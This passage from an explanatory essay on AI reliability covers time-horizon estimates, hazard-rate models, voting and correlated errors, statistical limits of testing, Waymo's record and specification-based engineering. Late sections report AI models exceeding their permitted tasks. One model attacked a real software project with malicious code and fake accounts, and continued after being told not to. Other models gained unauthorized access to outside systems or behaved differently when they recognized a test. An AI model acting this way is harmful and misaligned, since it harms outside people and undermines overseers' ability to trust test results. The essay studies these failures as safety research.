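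The estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that the tests contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated the human times for those rather than measured them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

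METR's original tasks were self-contained, and a computer could score them. The November update added some that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

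Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. Extrapolating METR's chart gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size is not, because the 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a different index and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam acknowledges.

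### The constant-hazard model

Neither 50% nor 80% is close to the success rates that critical work requires. METR gives three reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to the choice of method and to any broken tasks. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but its current length can't be worked out from that rate alone.

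Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has already got. Minutes are measured by how long the task would take a human, and the chance of failing in each one is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

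The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the model was right, it suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

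In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested whether the hazard rate really is constant by fitting a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution. With *T*₅₀ as the 50% horizon, it gives the chance of success at a task of length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

This is Ord's model if *k* is 1, but if *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, but nearly the same *k*.

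These results led Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that the rate is probably not constant. For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord had thought, but worse at short ones. The table shows the difference for an illustrative agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Longest task if *k* = 1 | Longest task if *k* = 0.6 |
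|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

Both columns describe an agent with the same headline figure, but its 99% horizon is 17 times longer in one column than in the other.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve, which fitted slightly better and gave 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, because the curves nearly coincide where there are many results and differ where there are few. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

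Even METR's curve alone doesn't give a stable 99% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, and from these the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds. But METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks distort the whole fit. When its researcher counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours even though the agent's record had improved. With those figures, the 99% horizon is about four minutes, 16 times as long.

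The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible method on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in an agent could extend its 99% horizon across most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which none of the smooth formulas would predict.

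It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they work. These analyses infer the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, because they use only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. The low *k* for people may have a similar explanation, since METR's human results combine workers of different ability. The low *k* could also mean that people are better at correcting their own mistakes.

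If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did with *k* = 1, and about three years after with *k* = 0.6. Each further nine of reliability would take another 12 months with *k* = 1, or 20 with *k* = 0.6. This is slow compared with the recent growth in capability, but it isn't a permanent barrier if the trend continues.

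### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers can reduce errors without waiting for a better model by using redundancy, in which several parts do the same job so that the system keeps working when some fail. Computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much redundancy could reduce errors, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956).

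In von Neumann's design, a bundle of wires carries each signal instead of a single wire, and many copies of each component process it. Some copies fail, so a few wires carry the wrong signal. After each stage, another layer of equally unreliable components mixes the wires at random and compares them, which brings the bundle back toward the majority signal before errors can build up.

The design works if each component fails less than about 1% of the time. Von Neumann calculated that if components fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires would give the wrong result about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 wires about two times in ten billion. A machine can therefore be far more reliable than any of its parts, but the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently.

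The effect of that assumption is easy to see with a simple vote. Suppose three AI models answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from a fault that all of them share. On 0.1% of questions every model is wrong, and the vote is unanimous. The remaining errors are independent and add about 0.02%, for a total of 0.12%.

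| Voters | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

The last column never falls below 0.1%, however many voters are added. After the first few voters, the only way to make the system more reliable is to find voters that don't share the same faults.

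### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a very long task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

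The researchers treated each move as a separate task. They gave a small, cheap language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. Leaving out the earlier moves removed a possible source of confusion. The researchers asked the model for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They also discarded answers that were unusually long or wrongly formatted, since these are signs that a model's reasoning has gone wrong.

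The model was wrong on about 0.2% of individual moves, so without voting it would probably have failed within the first 350. With voting, if only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is about

(0.002 / 0.998)³,

or one in 120 million. Over the whole puzzle, this gives a 99% chance of success. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly.

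Requiring a four-vote lead would make errors about 500 times rarer still and take little more than one extra answer per move. Splitting and voting can therefore scale to much longer tasks without needing an impractical number of answers. A model that was wrong once in 500 moves became part of a system that made a million moves without a mistake, which is the best evidence yet for the third premise, that much lower failure rates are achievable.

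But the experiment succeeded only because the model's errors were occasional slips. If the wrong move had been its most likely answer in even one of the million positions, more votes would have made that mistake more certain. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting removes variance but not bias. Because the researchers supplied the rule for solving the puzzle, the experiment shows that a model can carry out a correct plan very reliably, but not that it can find one. A conventional program of a few lines could also have followed the rule perfectly.

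### Faults that independent teams share

Having different people build each version is an obvious way to get independent errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers then ran each program on a million test inputs.

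Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On some inputs, as many as eight failed.

Some students had independently misunderstood the same piece of geometry, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Even if no program influences another, voting can be useless when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program has an independent 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program is then wrong 1% of the time. A majority of three is also wrong 1% of the time, because it still fails on half of the hard inputs.

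Critics objected that the programmers were students, not professionals, and that the experiment covered only one problem. Both points limit how far the exact figures apply elsewhere. Using several versions still helped, since voting among these programs reduced failures considerably. But the experiment shows that engineers can't assume versions will fail independently just because different people wrote them.

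Language models have more reasons to fail together than those students did. Their developers train them with similar methods, on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would agree a third of the time.

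Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made especially similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing three weak models in a voting system with three strong ones will reduce errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all three.

This similarity also weakens checks in which one model reviews another's work, because the reviewer tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Even so, a second model from another company is usually worth having, since it catches some errors that a second copy of the first would miss. But if all the models learned the same wrong aim, they will agree on pursuing it.

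### Tasks that can be split and checked

The Tower of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. Each move is small and can be chosen from the current position alone. Exactly one answer is right, so a program can count identical answers as votes. The system can also finish voting before it moves a disk.

Some office work has most of these features. To enter 10,000 invoices into a database, a company could give each invoice to three models, record the amounts on which at least two agree, and send the rest to a clerk. An error on one invoice doesn't affect the others. Writing a report is harder to divide. Three models will write three different reports, and a report can contradict itself even if each paragraph is good. For actions such as sending an email, a vote only helps if it takes place before the action.

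Many long tasks can't be split into simple steps in advance. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Splitting helps least with tasks like these, so a million correct moves in a puzzle are compatible with a 99% horizon of minutes or seconds.

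Voting also can't help with tasks at which an agent consistently fails. For GPT-5, that was about a third of the tasks that take a person around two hours. Voting might help with another third, on which results were mixed, but only where the right answer was the most common one.

When answers can be checked well, the right one doesn't have to be the most common. If a program can test whether a piece of code works, an agent can write ten versions and keep one that passes. The reliability of the result then depends heavily on the check. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the task is so hard that the agent is right only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts it makes.

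## What testing can and cannot show

Checks, votes and safeguards can make a system more reliable, but people who depend on it still need to know how often the whole system fails. The direct way to find out is to run it many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, but when they are very rare, testers will usually see none, and it is hard to know how much that proves.

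### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record, solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

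*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 tasks without a failure show a failure rate below about 1%. Showing 99.9% reliability (three nines) takes 3,000 such tasks, and 99.999% (five nines) takes 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. If the developer fixes the fault, the result is a new system, and strictly speaking its count starts again at zero.

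Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show by testing that a system meets this limit, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years if they tested only one system.

### Two results from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for it to fail once would take over a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they noted that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

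Reliability growth models predict a repaired program's failure rate from the faults that engineers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight control after 23 fixes. But the last of those faults would affect only about one input in 100 trillion, and finding it would take 340,000 years.

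Voting between several versions doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and would probably never see it. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability hundreds of times over. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove an assumption of independence, but can never show that it is accurate enough for extremely reliable systems. The same is true of AI models that vote on an answer or check each other's work.

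In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini approached the question differently in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should expect from a system that has run for *t* hours without failing. If that person knew almost nothing beforehand and considered every failure rate equally plausible, the chance that the system survives another *s* hours is

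*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for *t* hours without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

If someone has good reasons to trust the system before testing, and those reasons are worth *b* hours of clean running, the chance that it will run for *s* more hours without failing after a clean test of *t* hours becomes (*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *s*). For an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test, *b* has to be 999,000. The test then supplies a thousandth of the evidence, and nearly all the confidence comes from what people believed before it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest."

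These results show that a system can be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. Flight-control software has an excellent record, although nobody could have demonstrated its reliability through testing in advance. Its engineers relied heavily on other evidence, such as written requirements and a controlled development process. That kind of evidence is much weaker for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training, so people have to rely more on tests.

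### A million copies at once

Copies of an AI model are much cheaper than copies of an aircraft, so testing for modest reliability targets is affordable. A large company could run 300,000 tasks in a day. A million copies running day and night would log three billion hours in about four months, an amount of testing that looked hopeless in 1993. Those hours would show that a system meets a target like aviation's only if several conditions held.

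Test results also assume that the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues want developers to record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.2, so a four-month test could finish just as a new model replaced the one that had passed. A small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, so the old results would keep some of their value, but nobody can say how much when the claim is a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

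The situations also have to be representative, and even three billion hours of ordinary use include few unusual ones. If one kind of emergency occurs once in ten million hours, the copies will meet it about 300 times. Handling it correctly every time would show only that the model mishandles fewer than 1% of such emergencies.

Independence is harder to achieve with copies than with separately designed systems. If a million copies all work through the same 1,000 scenarios, the result is closer to 1,000 trials than to a million. Copies in real use receive more varied inputs, but they all run during the same four months, with the same news and the same software updates. For a fault that would make every copy fail at once, the test provides only four months of experience, however many copies take part. By the rule of three, four months without such a failure rules out only rates above about nine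 a year.

Finally, a record includes only the failures that people notice. If they notice only one severe failure in ten, a record with no known failures gives a bound of 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard failures can be to notice. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

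Even if all these conditions hold, a larger fleet needs a lower failure rate per copy. To show that a fleet fails less than once a year, its developers need to run the whole fleet for three years without a failure. This is true for a fleet of any size, because each extra copy adds as much risk in use as it adds evidence. Showing that the annual risk of an irreversible catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such years. Developers could shorten this by testing many more copies than people use, but if the AI did a large share of the world's work, there would soon not be enough computers to run the extra copies.

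### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars have been the largest public test of a learned system with deaths at stake. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much test driving would be enough. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into public use.

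This forecast has held up well. Ten years later, in June 2026, Waymo reached 271 million driverless miles by running a taxi service, so public use provided the evidence that test driving could not provide beforehand.

Waymo's mileage still doesn't prove what 275 million miles without a death would have proved. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Including that death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

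The evidence about less severe crashes is much better because there are more of them to count. Waymo counted about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against 58 for average human drivers. The long-run average could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9, but even 9 would be 85% fewer than 58. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries of any kind, a reduction of 82%.

Averages can hide differences between places. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered four cities, and the robotaxis did worse than human drivers in one of them, Austin.

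The record also covers only certain kinds of road. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the data come from urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. The company began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, but had to pause in May 2026 because of incidents at construction zones. It changed its system and gradually resumed from late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

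Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had given little information about how Waymo's cars would handle freeway roadworks. An attempted repair failed to prevent more incidents of the same kind. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

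The three cars in the closure also illustrate how copies fail together. Waymo's first recall, in 2024, followed a similar case. Two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both wrongly predicted how it would move while being towed at an odd angle. In a crash rate, these count as two events in millions of miles, but the second collision was almost bound to follow the first because both cars had the same fault.

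### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Testers can simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. Suppose construction closures affect one in 10,000 of a self-driving car's trips. If engineers simulate 10,000 closures and the car mishandles ten, they can estimate that closures cause a failure on one trip in ten million. Seeing ten such failures in ordinary driving would take about 100 million trips. The method only works for situations that testers have thought of and whose frequency they know.

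Testing is also more practical for systems that rarely have to make a dangerous decision. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight computer handling ten inputs a second would need about 1.1 million years of testing. A program with the same reliability target that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 months. This is encouraging for AI with restricted powers. In the earlier example, where only one action in a billion could cause an irreversible catastrophe, each dangerous action could have a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million. Developers could show this with about 110 million simulated tests without a failure, provided the simulations were realistic and someone could judge every result. Butler and Finelli warned that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

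Other methods look for signs of failure in runs that succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a given harmful answer, even if that probability was tiny. As the number of prompts grows, the highest of these probabilities, *p*, tends to rise so that −ln(−ln *p*) lies close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 110 for the worst of a million.

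Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they used to fit the line, and most came within a factor of ten of the measured value. With that accuracy, a developer can tell when a behaviour absent from a small test will probably appear once millions of people use the model, but not whether the model meets a strict limit or misses it by a factor of ten.

Levy and Perl describe a method called RoMA, which estimates how often small random changes to an input, such as an image, would make a neural network give a wrong answer. It makes many such changes and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each one. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. On networks of about 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and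 took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But the scores don't always follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl give the example of language models tested with random typing errors. They also note that RoMA covers random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

All such forecasts extrapolate from failures that are common enough to measure to rarer ones. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate for moderate reliability to be accurate for extreme reliability. Extending a smooth curve can't predict a failure whose cause is separate from those of the measured failures, such as the CrowdStrike crash, which happened the first time a pattern used a particular field. The forecasts also assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, but inputs can change at any time, a problem known as distribution shift.

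### When a model recognizes a test

Simulated tests are also less reliable if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner whenever their software detected an emissions test. A language model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests and its training may include many exercises that resemble them.

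If a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests count towards the rule of three, and the bound on its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognizes all of them, a clean record gives no information about how it behaves outside testing.

In July 2026, researchers had an unusual chance to compare a real failure with simulated ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst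 run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers. The institute found that no real-world harm had resulted.

During the attack, the model described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained what it did. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs, they had the model resume the task from each edited summary, with another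 program imitating the internet so that it could not affect anyone. In others, they gave it the same summaries and asked directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

The model had the same information when it answered questions as when it acted, so missing facts couldn't explain a difference between its answers and its actions. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm.

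A safety test made up only of questions would therefore have greatly overstated how safe Mythos 5 was, because the model could give the right answer about harm without acting on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they had no access to the details of that training.

The institute also ran eight models through 100 varied simulated scenarios to see how widespread the problem was. Each model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

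| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
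| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models got perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might score worse if attacking were easier or if it were more skilled.

Opus 5.5's score looks better, and Anthropic's later models appear to improve on Mythos 5. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

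Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes its targets are imaginary may attack them even though it would have spared real ones. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers left the model out of the replays of the July incident for the same reason.

The investigation also covers only cybersecurity exercises and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines their behaviour. But in July, Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that the situation is simulated.

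## Specification, understanding and proof

Engineers sometimes have to build things that must work the first time, in conditions no laboratory can fully reproduce. NASA, for example, could not test its Parker Solar Probe in the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, before launching it. Without a long record of successful trials, engineers rely on exact requirements and on understanding a device well enough to predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tested.

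Steven Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built sensors and electronics for the probe, as well as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He doesn't call himself an expert in this kind of engineering, but he watched it closely. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes what his colleagues did:

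- They knew exactly what the device had to do in every situation they cared about.
- They knew the conditions it would meet, such as temperatures, vibrations and attempts to sabotage it.
- They built models that connected the tolerances of each component to the performance of the whole device, including what would happen if a component failed.
- They compared those models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests, and with realistic full-scale tests where possible.
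- They checked the finished device against the design, and the design against what its users needed.

The tests were meant to produce measurements rather than a pass or a fail. Suppose a bracket may bend by at most 5 millimetres, and a model predicts that it will bend by 2 under a test load. The engineers measure 4. The bracket has passed, but the model is wrong by a factor of two, which a record of the pass alone would not show. If the load in flight is twice the test load, the model predicts a safe 4 millimetres, but the bracket will bend by about 8.

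A few tests can therefore support a claim about many untested conditions, provided they confirm a model that covers those conditions. The solar probe component worked on its first visit to the corona. Its designers based their models on well-established physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts a language model's behaviour from its weights.

### An AI company founder

Byrnes was partly replying to Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam had criticized people worried about extinction from AI for their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields." A year later he complained that almost nobody working on alignment wanted to "sit down and actually write a damn specification." He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

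Byrnes admires the same practices but can't see how to apply them to the AI that companies will most want. The specification for one of his colleagues' sensors might say how many milliseconds may pass between measurements and how much noise is allowed. He asks what the specification would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI founder would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it ought to do. It would also make decisions too quickly and in too many places for people to judge each one.

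Yet Byrnes thinks such an AI needs these practices even more than a sensor does. Developers can test it in safe settings, but at some point many copies will have their first opportunity to spread around the world, invent new technologies and entrench their own power. If they make bad decisions then, people may not get a second chance. Byrnes concludes that engineering of this kind is the bare minimum, but admits he doesn't know how to do it for AI. He suspects the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions.

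He also rejects the idea that gradual progress removes the problem. If you fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help much to test one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth. The analogy is persuasive for failures with a threshold, such as an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, but less so for failures that first appear in a milder form. For example, Mythos 5's attack on a public software project in July 2026 did no real-world harm, and it gave researchers a failure to study before anything worse happened.

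One commenter on the post agreed with Byrnes about future AI but explained why many people find his view counterintuitive. Much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing a huge specification for how the model should respond to questions about bioweapons, medical treatment or its own consciousness, so Achiam's proposal is close to what companies do now. But unlike with a sensor, nobody can calculate whether a trained model will comply with its specification.

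### Specifying only what must not happen

Several readers replied that we need to specify only what an AI founder must not do, rather than everything it should do. One pointed out that the law already does this for human founders.

Byrnes had anticipated the reply. He argued that a clever AI trained to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, and that developers who train an AI to obey the spirit could replace all 300 pages with "Don't do bad things." The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because even a founder who sincerely wants to behave well has to look up the tax rate, and an AI with good intentions would need details too. But Byrnes is right that a longer list won't give an AI good intentions.

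Another reader recommended STAMP, an approach to accidents developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then look for states of the system in which something beyond their control could cause a loss, and design the system to stay out of those states. In the reader's example, the loss to prevent is a lightning strike on a device. Engineers can't control lightning, so they require that the device never be outside during a thunderstorm.

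For an AI founder, one possible loss is that staff go unpaid. The dangerous state is a bank balance smaller than the next payroll, because the company might then be unable to pay its staff if a customer paid late. The company could therefore prohibit the AI from making any payment that takes the balance below the next payroll, and its bank could enforce the rule without knowing anything about the AI's strategy. This works well for foreseeable losses and measurable states. People can also write a rule that the AI must not manipulate its investors, but no instrument can measure manipulation the way a bank measures a balance.

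Other suggestions would limit what the AI can affect. Troynikov, another commenter, proposed applying reliability engineering to the physical resources an AI needs, such as computing power and electricity. One example was a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts a data centre's power. Engineers can make a switch very reliable because it is simple. But somebody must know when to use it, and it can't undo earlier harm or stop copies running elsewhere. Another reader preferred AI that does useful work without acting on the world, such as finding mathematical proofs. A third wanted developers to aim for 99.99% success on much narrower tasks. Byrnes replied with his example of the car that works well only on a dry indoor track.

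These replies show that people could get a lot of value from AI whose dangerous actions they can list and block. Byrnes doubts that companies will stop there, because fully autonomous founders would be worth so much money. His argument is about what companies will choose to build rather than what engineers can make safe.

### Two proofs about ordinary software

When people can state a requirement exactly, a proof can sometimes replace tests. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, with a computer checking each step. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data-compression program whose developers wanted users to get back exactly the file they had compressed. Testers could check this for millions of files, but the proof covers every possible file and every compression setting.

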